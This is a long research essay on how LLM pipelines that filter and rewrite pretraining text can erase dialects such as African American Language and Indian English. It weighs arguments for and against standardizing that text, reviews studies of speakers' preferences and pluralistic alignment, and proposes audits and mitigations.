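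Evidence of lasting change is weaker. The review cites research in which people softened their accents when they spoke to voice assistants. They may have done so only to be understood and gone back to their usual accents afterward. The jump in "delve into" in 2023 news is ambiguous too, because journalists may have picked up the phrase or left it in text that a chatbot drafted. To tell the difference, researchers would need to study what people write or say without help after months of using a model.

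In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) treats the loop as conditional, using the example of Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. If AI tools work badly in Hakka, people may switch to a dominant language for some tasks and so write less Hakka for later models to learn from. If the tools work well but favor one form of the language, schools and websites may spread that form. But speakers can correct the output, and institutions can support the language or collect more varied text. AI could also help people write more Hakka without making it much more uniform. Chang offers these as hypotheses to test and does not measure how often each happens.

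None of this research compares people who used a model trained on rewritten text with people who used another model. Even if assistants make people write more alike, rewriting the corpus may add little to an effect that later tuning would produce anyway.

### The missing audit

No one appears to have published an audit of dialect in a rewritten pretraining corpus. The research on viewpoint covers essays, assistants and deliberate safety rewriting, but not accidental changes across a released corpus.

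An audit would start by matching rewrites with their source documents. For AAL, the auditors would need a corpus that contains enough of it. The detector Deas and colleagues used flagged about nine pages per million in FineWeb-Edu. If four in ten of those really contained AAL, as in C4, the auditors would have to search roughly 140 million pages to find 500 usable ones. In the less filtered RedPajama-v2, they would have to search fewer than a million. If nobody has released rewrites of those pages, the auditors could produce them with published prompts.

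People who speak the variety should then mark its features in both versions, including forms that survive but lose their meaning. The auditors should report each type of rewrite separately, because turning text into a table loses different things than paraphrasing it. A blind comparison like the one proposed for student essays would be enough to check viewpoint.

Software could do some of this for British and American English. Nayeem and Rafiei built a tool that scores a text by whether its two- to five-word phrases are more common in American or British books. It correctly classified 93 percent of 1,500 news passages. Running it on a million British pages before and after rewriting would show whether rewriting had made them more American. The tool would be harder to adapt to AAL, which has no comparable collection of published books.

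To test inheritance, researchers would also have to train one model on a set of human-written pages and another on rewrites of the same pages, with the same mix-in data and number of tokens. Several runs of each would help separate real differences from chance. They would then compare how well the two models answer questions in AAL and mainstream English, how well they predict unseen text by AAL speakers, and which forms they use when they continue such text.

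The questions would need to avoid the flaw that Harvey and colleagues found in paired tweets, which differed in formality as well as dialect. AAL speakers could write pairs that differ only in grammar, such as "Landlord be raising the rent" and "Landlord is always raising the rent." If the model trained on rewrites did worse only on the AAL versions, that would be good evidence that the rewriting had reduced its knowledge of AAL.

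## When is rewriting toward a standard justified?

A developer who calls a web page "low quality" is both describing it, perhaps as short or badly formatted, and criticizing it. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985 for ideas that describe and evaluate at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists treachery, brutality and courage among his examples. Calling someone courageous describes how they act in danger and praises them for it.

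Thick words, which describe and evaluate at once, can make a preference look like a fact. If a prompt asked for "English that resembles Wikipedia," people could reasonably ask why anyone should want that, but "high-quality English" seems to need no justification. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) borrows the term "descriptive masquerade" for value judgments that pass as description. In its example, a hiring manager asks a model which applicant is most qualified. The model applies one meaning of "qualified," and the manager takes the answer for an objective assessment.

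### Can benchmarks define quality?

Developers usually answer by defining good text as whatever makes the next model score higher. Some psychologists have tried something similar with intelligence, another thick concept, by replacing the everyday idea with a statistical factor, *g*, which captures the tendency of people who do well on one mental task to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) argue in *Making Intelligence* that this doesn't remove the value judgments, because researchers must still decide which abilities matter and what a test should predict. They make the same argument about AI benchmarks.

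Some invented numbers show how much can depend on the choice of tests. Suppose a model trained on rewritten text scores 70 on science questions and 40 on understanding dialect, while one trained on the original text scores 66 and 60. If dialect counts for a share *w* of the total, the scores are:

- rewritten text: 70 − 30*w*
- original text: 66 − 6*w*

The two texts have equal "quality" when *w* is one-sixth. If one of twelve equally weighted benchmarks tests dialect, the rewritten text has higher "quality," but if three do, the original does, even though neither text has changed.

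Defining quality by benchmarks is still an improvement, because other people can check the scores and argue about the weights. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li praise HELM, a set of tests for language models, because its developers openly present their choice of tasks as a judgment about what matters to society. But a developer who tests only standard English leaves dialect out of the definition of quality, even if unintentionally. Deas and colleagues suspect that this is one reason corpora contain so little African American Language (AAL).

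Even an agreed measure of quality can conflict with other goals. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) gives the example of medical records from an underserved area, which may be full of gaps. Leaving them out makes the dataset cleaner but less representative, and there is no statistical way to decide which matters more. A developer who wants to justify rewriting therefore has to explain what purpose it serves and who benefits.

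### Arguments for rewriting

One justification is that a shared standard helps people communicate and get ahead. In *Language Is Power* (1997), the linguist John Honey argued that standard English gives people access to knowledge and opportunity, and that linguists who insist all varieties are equal are doing disadvantaged children a disservice. The educator Lisa Delpit, whose politics were very different, made a related case in "The Silenced Dialogue" (1988). She wrote that middle-class children learn the codes of power at home, and that teachers should teach those codes explicitly to everyone else. She also wanted teachers to value the language children bring to school, and to admit that the codes are arbitrary.

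Honey and Delpit make good arguments for teaching people standard English, but the arguments don't apply as well to rewriting a corpus. They wanted to add to what a child knows, whereas standardizing a forum post teaches its writer nothing. Models already have plenty of standard English to learn from, and AAL is so rare in the corpora that rewriting it could hardly make a model better at job applications. It could make the model worse at helping the students Delpit had in mind, because a tutor has to know what "Landlord be raising the rent" means to explain how to put it into formal English.

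If models handle a variety badly, its speakers have to adapt. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) cites research linking models' weaker performance on nonstandard varieties to the scarcity of those varieties in training data. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) concludes that people who want a model to understand their regional dialect must generally pay for a proprietary one and send it their data, while most people who use a free model on their own computer have to switch to the prestige variety.

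Rewriting is easier to justify when the text would otherwise be deleted. If a filter rejects the post about the broken pump, no model will learn from it that a cheap capacitor might save someone the price of a new motor. A rewritten version could pass that on, and losing the phrase "Do one thing" would matter little to someone whose pump has just stopped. Rewriting such posts instead of deleting them would also let more people contribute knowledge to the corpus.

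Rewriting a page seems generous only when the alternative is discarding it, but the developer chose the filter that would discard it and could keep the page as it is. There can be good reasons to discard a page, since computation is limited and some pages are a mess. In that case, the need to save the page justifies fixing whatever made it unusable, such as scrambled line breaks. Changing the grammar needs a separate reason, such as evidence that Indian English makes a page less useful for training, and the rewriting experiments haven't tested that.

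A third argument is that including dialect in a corpus may do its speakers more harm than good, since much of what looks like African American Language (AAL) online isn't by native speakers. Deas and colleagues had annotators judge AAL texts from C4, whose blocklist had already removed many offensive pages. The annotators considered 24.5 percent of the texts stereotypical or harmful and 28.9 percent inappropriate for a model to produce. These percentages are not very reliable, because the annotators agreed on stereotypes no more often than expected by chance.

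Models do produce caricatures. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models play African Americans telling their life stories. Common themes included absent fathers, gangs, and basketball as an escape. The grammar also differed from real speech. In 272 real interviews, speakers used habitual "be" about 30 times per 10,000 sentences, while the models used it 5 to 14 times. One model used "ain't" three times as often as the real speakers, and another hardly used it at all. Dunlap and McCoy didn't trace these errors to particular training texts, but fake and exaggerated AAL in the corpora could well contribute.

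The obvious remedy for imitation AAL is to remove it. If a developer instead standardizes everything a detector flags, "Ball out by clicking the link below" becomes another advertisement in mainstream English, and the tenant's post is lost as a genuine example of AAL. But sorting real AAL from imitation takes people who know the variety, and they can't read millions of pages. The worry about caricature is therefore a fair reason to be careful about adding more AAL from the web, but not a good reason to rewrite what native speakers wrote.

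### Arguments against rewriting

In 1974, the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an American organization of writing teachers, adopted "Students' Right to Their Own Language." The statement affirmed students' right to their own varieties of language and rejected the idea that only one American dialect was acceptable. April Baker-Bell, in *Linguistic Justice* (2020), goes further than Delpit. She objects to teaching Black students to switch to mainstream English as protection against discrimination, because this asks them to change and does nothing about the racism. On this view, a developer who standardizes AAL treats it as a problem to fix.

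But rewriting a web page is different from correcting a student's language, and respecting a variety doesn't require preserving every document written in it. A corpus could contain thousands of rewritten manuals and still have plenty of African American Language. The argument from equal recognition is much stronger against a policy that leaves almost none of a variety in the corpus. Baker-Bell's point about who has to change also applies to users who must switch varieties before a model understands them.

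Most people whose pages developers rewrite never consented to the rewriting, but most never consented to training on the originals either, so an objection based on consent alone would rule out much of pretraining. Keeping the original wording can also be worse for the author. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American Language (AAL) without its speakers' consent and involvement could increase privacy risks.

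Still, someone who posts in public accepts that strangers will read the post, but not necessarily that a company will change it. This matters little if a model turns the pump post into a list of steps, since nobody would take the list for the writer's own words. It matters more when the rewrite stays in the first person. If a model changes "Keep your money till he fix it" to "I decided to be patient with my landlord," the corpus contains a first-person account that no tenant gave.

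The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is about wrongs done to people as knowers. In one of these, testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less because of prejudice about who they are. A filter that marks down AAL grammar does something similar. Rewriting fits the idea less well, because a rewriter changes a professor's prose too, and readers may well find the standardized version more credible.

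Another of Fricker's distinctions, which she takes from the philosopher Edward Craig, fits better. An informant shares what they know, while a source of information, such as the rings of a tree, is something people extract facts from. It is fine to extract facts from a person too, but wrong to treat them as good for nothing else. A rewriter comes close to that when it keeps the information about the capacitor from the pump post but drops "These repair fellows are simply looting us", because the writer was also making an accusation.

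Fricker's second kind of injustice, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of what is happening to them. Her best-known example is sexual harassment before the term existed, when women had to find their own words for it. A rewriter might have changed their accounts to "flirting," the nearest established term. New words for an experience often start out informal, so a preference for established vocabulary could slow their spread. How serious this is depends on how many such words rewriting removes. In the study of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, vocabulary survived better than politeness markers. People can also develop new concepts by talking to each other, without a model.

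The last objection is about scale. Changing one habitual "be" harms nobody, but a developer who changes a million may leave the next model unable to understand the form. Derek Parfit described a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that raises every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. The case is puzzling because each torturer can say that their own button made no difference. A developer running one rewriter over a whole corpus cannot say this, because it makes all the changes. But ten companies could each say it if each standardized part of the web and none removed enough to matter alone.

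Aggregation also favors rewriting, since a tiny gain in clarity on each of a million pages could add up to a better model. And if only the total matters, a developer can rewrite some AAL as long as enough remains. The objection therefore supports a limit on how much of a variety developers rewrite, but it doesn't entitle the tenant to have a particular post left alone.

### What speakers say they want

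Research suggests that AAL speakers don't always want chatbots and writing tools to use AAL. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), 12 university students who regularly used AAL rated written chatbot conversations with replies in mainstream English or in one of three strengths of AAL. The students rated the mainstream version best on every quality measured, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and suitability to the chatbot's role.

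The results were different for spoken replies. Eight students, some of whom had also rated the text, preferred an African American voice to a standard American one, and liked it best when it spoke mainstream English. The groups were very small, and the strongest AAL versions used many respelled words, which may have put people off.

Participants in a larger experiment also favored mainstream English. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) asked 498 AAL speakers to answer hard questions about short videos, with suggestions from two simulated assistants, one using AAL and the other mainstream English. The roughly 400 who recognized the AAL trusted the mainstream assistant slightly more (by 0.19 standard deviations) and accepted its suggestions slightly more often (by 0.12). When asked to choose between the two, they clearly preferred the mainstream one. Some participants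 objected to mimicry, especially by a system that non-Black people had programmed. Others criticized AAL itself, including one who said the AAL assistant sounded as if it didn't know "how to speak proper English."

What people want also depends on the setting. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans about situations from customer service to text messages. Most answers favored either mainstream English or an option that let users switch to AAL themselves. Participants wanted mainstream English for email but were more open to software that automatically matched their own language in texts. In a separate test, 228 Black Americans generally rated AAL generated by models as highly as transcripts of real speech. The models were first given a few authentic examples, which may be why they did better than in Dunlap and McCoy's study.

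People can want a model to understand AAL without wanting it to speak AAL. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use writing tools. Many liked help with sounding professional. But they were annoyed when software didn't recognize ordinary words, for example when it suggested "flake" for "fleek," and one said of such tools, "it wasn't built for us." When ChatGPT continued a participant's gossipy message in the same style, she called it "almost disrespectful" and compared it to 1970s movies. Two others thought an assistant that could speak AAL would be more inclusive.

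In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) built the same distinction into a dataset of nine national varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Scottish English. They asked native speakers, many of them linguists, which grammatical features people use and which a model should use. Depending on the variety, the speakers said models should avoid up to 90 percent of the features on a standard list. Some of those are habits of speech, such as the "like" in "I am, like, really tired," which few people would want in a chatbot's writing in any variety.

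For decisions about a corpus, whether a model understands a dialect matters more than whether it writes in it. A developer can teach a model to answer in mainstream English after pretraining, but the model will struggle to understand forms it has rarely seen. Standardizing what AAL speakers write would therefore work against people who want a model to understand them, and other people's preference for standard answers doesn't justify it. None of these studies asked people directly about rewriting their text, though, and someone who is happy with a chatbot that answers in mainstream English could still object to a company rewriting their posts.

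### Does a preference formed under stigma count?

People who have heard all their lives that AAL is bad English might prefer mainstream English for that reason. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that people form by adjusting their wishes to their circumstances (Jon Elster, *Sour Grapes*, 1983). If the preference is adaptive, developers who satisfy it could be reinforcing the prejudice that produced it. Finch and colleagues suggest a milder explanation, that people are used to technology that speaks mainstream English.

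The evidence for stigma is mixed. In the video experiment, only 1.6 percent of AAL speakers' comments called the AAL assistant's language improper, while 15.6 percent called the mainstream assistant easy to understand. Comments also often praised the mainstream assistant as "professional", and the same stigma strongly influences what counts as professional. But disliking a machine's imitation of your community or preferring an African American voice is hardly a sign of shame.

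It would also be patronizing to overrule people because their preferences were shaped by their history, since everyone's are. A better approach is to test whether the preference lasts when conditions improve. Researchers could give AAL speakers an assistant that uses the variety well and let them switch the variety on and off for several months. Until then, developers should probably respect the preference when a chatbot talks to the people who hold it. But the preference is not enough to decide what happens to other people's writing, because those people haven't expressed it.

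### Three cases

If the tenant asks a chatbot to turn the complaint into a formal letter to the landlord, the chatbot should do it, because the tenant chose the purpose, can read the result, and can reject any change. Mainstream English may also get a better response from the landlord, which is the kind of advantage Delpit had in mind. The chatbot can still do the job badly, for example by misreading the habitual "be." If the tenant had asked only for a spelling check, rewriting the grammar would go beyond the request.

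Suppose a developer rewrites a pump manufacturer's repair manual for a corpus. The developer hasn't asked the company, but the manual is meant to help people repair pumps, and a clearer version serves that purpose. Technical writers often accept much stricter rules than a rewriter would impose. Aerospace companies, for instance, use Simplified Technical English, which limits vocabulary and grammar so that mechanics everywhere read an instruction the same way. The main danger is an error such as changing "must" to "should" in a safety warning, which could get someone hurt, so the developer needs to check the content closely. If the manual was in Indian English, the rewrite would remove some evidence of how Indian engineers write, which is a reason to keep the original as well.

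Rewriting a personal story is much harder to justify. Suppose someone posts, "Grandmama be humming when she cook. Sunday she wasn't. I knew before the doctor did." A rewriter might produce, "My grandmother usually hums while she cooks. When she was silent on Sunday, I became concerned about her health." This gets the habitual "be" right and would probably pass a check on meaning, but it changes "I knew" to "I became concerned." Most of the story's value is in how this person told it, since a model could find almost all of its information elsewhere. The developer should keep it as written or leave it out. If a longer story contains useful facts about an illness, a third-person summary would be more honest than a rewrite that still says "I."

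The pump post is partly a manual and partly a story. A developer could reasonably turn the repair into a tutorial and keep both versions. If there is room for only one, the original seems better, because a model can learn about the capacitor from it and also learn what the writer thought of the mechanic.

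## What would pluralistic alignment require of a rewriting pipeline?

A developer can't judge billions of pages one at a time, so they need a standard for the whole corpus to decide what to rewrite. Research on pluralistic alignment offers some candidates. It aims to build AI systems that serve people with differing values and ways of speaking, instead of following one averaged norm. Researchers designed these standards for a model's answers, so they need some adapting before they can be applied to its training text.

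### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window," the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked whether tenants should withhold rent, the model would set out every defensible view.
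- **Steerable pluralism.** The model takes on a particular perspective when asked, such as that of a tenants' organizer.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30 percent of tenants would withhold rent, about 30 percent of the model's answers should favor it.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey research up to October 2026 and keep these three definitions. They add that a claim of pluralism is incomplete until someone says whose views count. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group support a policy. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall average of 50 percent right but is 60 points off for each group. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that aimed at one of the three kinds of pluralism and compared a model with real people's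 views. None tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

### From answers to corpora

Overton pluralism would require a corpus to cover every reasonable viewpoint and language variety often enough for a model to learn each one. Individual documents can still be one-sided.

Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of presented views that people really hold. A corpus also needs both. Advertisements that imitate African American Language (AAL) would raise a count of AAL pages without helping a model learn how AAL speakers write.

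Steerable pluralism would require variation in the corpus to be labeled and recoverable, because a model can only switch between ways of writing if it learns which belongs where. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a way to teach this that adds almost no computation. They put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without labels. Starting a prompt with "en.wikipedia.org" then made the model's output less toxic. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on benchmarks as one trained the usual way on 50 percent more text.

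Scrambled web addresses also worked as labels, apparently because labels help mainly by showing which pages belong together. A developer could therefore label text by source without naming the source. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that models trained on news with such labels got better at adapting their answers to the country, and that most of the benefit came from the web address alone. But *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cites research in which labels helped only when the prompt was long enough to show what kind of text it came from. None of these experiments tested dialect.

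Rewriting can make such labels misleading. If the post about the broken pump becomes encyclopedia prose but keeps its forum's address, the model learns that people on that forum write like encyclopedists. Developers should therefore label rewrites as rewrites and record which page each came from, so that someone can recover the original.

Distributional pluralism would require the rewritten text to reflect norms in the same proportions as some population. These proportions matter because a model learns in pretraining to predict the next word, and its average error is smallest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Sorensen and colleagues suggest pretraining on more text from a population as one way to represent it better.

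A corpus can't always meet all three requirements. If a variety makes up 0.1 percent of a population's writing, a model may need a larger share in its training data to learn it, and the corpus would then overrepresent that variety.

### Why the corpus matters if tuning comes later

Tuning a model after pretraining, as developers usually do it, seems to narrow what the model learned in pretraining. This is the main reason to doubt that developers can leave pluralism to the tuning stage, even though tuning changes how a model answers far more visibly than a few dialect pages could.

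Sorensen and colleagues compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with tuned versions of the same models. They measured how far each model's answers to survey questions were from people's answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The distance between Americans' answers and those of Google's Gemma 7B was 0.36 before tuning and 0.52 after. The tuned model was also further from people's answers in nearly all the other pairs.

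Those models are old now, but a test of newer ones in August 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three pairs of base and tuned models answer 59 questions about economics as if they were survey participants. The base models' answers were closer to the real spread in every comparison. They shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70 percent of their true size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. But on one of two measures of error, the base models did better than an even split between the possible answers only 11 times out of 21.

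When Grief-Albert and colleagues instead asked the models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer, the tuned models generally did better. Tuned models therefore still seem to contain information about the spread of opinion, but they are less likely to write like the people who hold those opinions. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result for conversation. Tuned models were much worse at predicting human text than their own output, while base models predicted both about equally well.

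Tuning doesn't reduce every kind of pluralism. According to slides from a Stanford course, current tuning increases Overton pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites the plausible explanation that tuned models give long answers, which tend to mention several views.

Developers can also tune models in ways designed to keep variety. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) confirmed that ordinary tuning often makes models worse at adapting to examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. They then tuned base models on data from more than 40 sources in which many answers are valid. In 15 new multiple-choice comparisons, the tuned models matched the base model's accuracy in ten, exceeded it in three and fell below it in two. Even this method mostly preserved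 what pretraining had supplied.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, show how methods applied after pretraining still draw on it. They had a base model guess a group's answers to survey questions, choosing the guesses that fit together best, and then used those guesses as examples to steer a tuned model. On questions from many countries, the steered model was right 71.7 percent of the time, about the same as when the examples were real survey answers (71.2 percent). But the method produced no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and results for Brazil got worse. They suspect the method works least well for groups that appear rarely in the pretraining data, though they didn't measure how often each group appears.

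None of these experiments changed the pretraining corpus, so we can only infer that a narrower corpus would leave later methods with less to work with. The best direct evidence comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. With 10 percent 4chan text, the base model's toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But after tuning on AI-generated ratings of answers, the model trained with 4chan text scored 27, compared with 39 for the one trained without it. The benefit shrank once the share of 4chan text passed a certain point.

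Li and colleagues think the model formed a clearer concept of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. Similarly, a model that has seen plenty of AAL might be easier to teach when to use it. But these experiments didn't test that, and 10 percent is a far larger share than AAL has in any current corpus.

### Would a small share be enough?

Developers could reply that a model can learn a language variety from relatively little text. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, even 0.01 percent is a billion tokens, the equivalent of thousands of books. Khan and colleagues' experiment with Québec French supports this, since models learned many regional expressions from 30 million tokens of extra training. But those models were trained on the Québec text in a separate final stage, not with it scattered through the rest of the data.

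Scattering material through a larger corpus can greatly reduce how much of it a model learns. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text and tested how many details a model could recall. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25 percent of the text or less, and recall began to climb steadily only above 30 percent. Training for longer hardly helped. At 20 percent, the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

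Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model reduces its errors most by learning what appears most often, so a small model has no room left for rare facts. A larger model has more room, so it can learn those facts when they make up a smaller share of the training data.

These thresholds probably overstate the problem for grammar. The biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, while habitual "be" is a single pattern that recurs across many texts. Regional vocabulary is more like the biographies, because a model has to learn each expression separately. A large model might therefore learn the grammar from a small share of AAL but miss many of the words. That is a guess, and the smallest share from which a model can learn a dialect is unknown.

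Rewriting could even help models learn rare expressions, provided the rewriter was told to keep them. Gu and colleagues found that models learned more rare facts when the researchers added compact rephrasings of them, because each fact then appeared more often. A developer could make rare expressions appear more often in the same way.

### A small audit

A developer could measure these losses with an audit. Suppose a crawl contains a million pages in three varieties of English. A filter keeps a tenth of them, and a model then rewrites each remaining page once, replacing the original. The audit counts a page as mainstream if rewriting removes its dialect features.

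| | Mainstream American English | Indian English | AAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | 900,000 (90%) | 80,000 (8%) | 20,000 (2%) |
| After filtering | 93,600 (93.6%) | 6,000 (6%) | 400 (0.4%) |
| After rewriting | 96,900 (96.9%) | 3,000 (3%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| Retention ratio, filtering | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Retention ratio, rewriting | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Retention ratio, both steps | 1.08 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

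The retention ratio is a variety's share after a step divided by its share before. Ratios multiply, so AAL ends up with 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of its original share. They also show where the loss happened. In this example, filtering reduced AAL's share slightly more than rewriting did, while rewriting reduced Indian English's share more.

To compare the whole mix with some reference, Wu and Bodhwani list the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a common choice. For each variety, let *p* be its share in the corpus, *q* its share in the reference and *m* the average of the two:

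JS = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The table compares each stage with three references: the original crawl, a company's American users, and the users of a company that also serves India. The percentages are for mainstream English, Indian English and AAL, in that order.

| Reference | Crawl | After filtering | After rewriting |
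|---|---|---|---|
| The crawl (90, 8, 2) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| American users (96, 1, 3) | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| American and Indian users (70, 25, 5) | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.109 |

Filtering had already made the corpus diverge from the crawl, and rewriting roughly triples that divergence. Measured against American users' writing, however, rewriting makes the corpus more representative, because it removes Indian English, which these users rarely write, and that outweighs the further loss of AAL. The score improves even though the corpus now has a thirtieth as much AAL as the users' own writing.

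A developer could thus defend or condemn the same pipeline by choosing the reference. The single score also doesn't show which variety is missing. Wu and Bodhwani recommend a separate check for rare answers that have vanished, which the retention ratios provide here.

### What developers could do

**Keeping originals beside rewrites** requires no extra generation, though the originals take up space in the training set. Mixing in original text also tends to improve benchmark scores. In the invented audit, keeping both versions would give 500 AAL pages out of 200,000, or 0.25 percent, which is better than 0.1 percent. But the 19,600 AAL pages that the filter rejected would still be missing. To recover some of them, a developer would have to sample originals from before the filter.

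**Leaving some documents alone** saves money because the rewriter has less to do. DataOrchestra already leaves some passages unchanged, though not to protect dialect. It is hard to recognize which pages to leave. The AAL detector that Deas and colleagues used makes too many mistakes to give a reliable count, but it might be good enough for this purpose. If it wrongly flags a page that has passed the other filters, that page only stays as its author wrote it.

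Preservation prompts add only a few words to the instructions, and they reduced average marker erasure by 29 percent in the experiment on Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. In the same study, Navneet and colleagues also tried generating five rewrites and picking the one with the highest score, calculated as similarity minus 0.3 times the erasure rate. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.85 that erased every marker would score 0.55, lower than one with a similarity of 0.75 that erased none. Picking the best of five reduced erasure by 31 percent, hardly better than the prompt. At the scale of FinePhrase, it would increase compute from about 14,700 GPU hours to roughly 73,500.

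Constrained decoding, which forces the rewriter to copy marked expressions, did better in a small test. But it needs a list of expressions for every variety, which linguists and speakers have to compile.

Using several rewriters would do little to prevent changes that they all make, so a developer who wants to preserve dialect would do better to choose one rewriter that preserves it.

**Checks for variety** could run automatically on every rewrite. In *IDIOLEX*, Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained models on Reddit comments to recognize how a sentence is written, regardless of its subject. The models assign similar lists of numbers to sentences by the same person or from the same regional forum. The resulting style similarity scores barely correlated with similarity of meaning (0.09 for Spanish and 0.19 for Arabic), so they might catch losses of variety that the usual meaning-based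 scores miss. A pipeline like RePro could use such a score as a reward alongside those for meaning and length.

The measure isn't ready to be used alone. Its best version identified the correct variety out of 26 Arabic varieties 66 percent of the time. Kantharuban and colleagues didn't test it on English. It also responds to register, so it would flag a tutorial even if the developer wanted one. Speakers would need to check a sample of what it flags.

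Publishing prompts takes almost no effort and lets outsiders reproduce a rewrite. It is much more useful if developers also name the rewriting model and link each rewrite to its source page. It is unclear whether publishing prompts alone would change what developers do.

**Dialect benchmarks** would affect every other choice, because developers pick recipes by test scores. Running one more test is cheap, and the main cost is paying speakers to write and check the questions. But developers usually compare recipes on small models, and Gu and colleagues warn that these can give almost no indication of what larger models will learn from rare data. Two recipes could both score near zero on AAL vocabulary at one billion parameters and differ widely at a hundred billion. Developers should test at more than one size before concluding that a recipe does no harm.

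### Giving speakers a say

Speakers of a variety could also help decide how a rewriter treats it. Whether this works depends on what choices they get, as a study of chatbot answers shows.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants picked their favorite from four answers to everyday requests, three of which the researchers selected to express different values. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, one answer might draw on their faith while another stays secular. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

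Recruiting a broader group of people doesn't solve this problem by itself. PRISM, an earlier dataset, had demographically balanced participants, but they chose among answers from 21 models that mostly expressed the same values. Models trained on it with standard methods learned little about preferences for more traditional answers, because participants rarely had the chance to express them.

Zhang and colleagues then asked a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values." The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the training methods could learn from the results. The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. Asking one model for variety worked better than sampling 21 models independently, which is another reason not to rely on several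 rewriters.

If a developer showed AAL speakers four mainstream English rewrites of the tenant's post, the speakers could pick the best one but couldn't say they preferred "Landlord be raising the rent." The options should include the original, a version with only the layout repaired, and deleting the post, which some people might prefer to either version. Asking three people about each of 500 posts, at two minutes a post, would take 50 hours per language variety. This would cost little compared with the computation, though paying people fairly and recruiting more than one kind of speaker would add to the cost.

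Asking a model for diverse versions works well for survey options but would be a poor way to fill a corpus, because the model would invent opinions and attach them to pages whose authors never held them. A developer who wants a wider range of views in the corpus should look for text by people who expressed them.

### Problems with pluralism as a standard

The web is a poor baseline for what a corpus should contain, because some people post constantly, others never post, and much of what looks like AAL online is imitation. Keeping every variety at its share of the crawl would preserve those distortions. Setting shares by number of speakers is also flawed, because people who speak a variety may seldom write in it. The crawl is still a good baseline for measuring what a pipeline did to the text it received. If AAL's share falls to a twentieth of what it was in the crawl, the pipeline caused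 that drop, whether or not the original share was fair.

Some viewpoints don't deserve preservation. Distributional pluralism gives common opinions more weight even when they are harmful, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Overton pluralism avoids this by including only reasonable answers, but then somebody has to define "reasonable." A call for a rent strike could count as harmful on the safety scale that Maini and colleagues used. Developers can keep a text in a corpus without endorsing it, however, and both the 4chan experiment and Maini and colleagues' results suggest that simply deleting harmful text isn't the best way to make a model safer. Concerns about harmful viewpoints hardly apply to dialect, because its grammar isn't dangerous.

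Members of a group also disagree with one another. AAL speakers, for example, differ about whether a chatbot should use AAL. If a developer filled a quota with the pages that use habitual "be" most often, a model would learn an exaggerated AAL, even if every page was authentic. A random sample of a variety's writers, including people who use only a few of its features, would be better. Wu and Bodhwani similarly argue that a model should preserve the agreement between groups' opinions as well as the differences.

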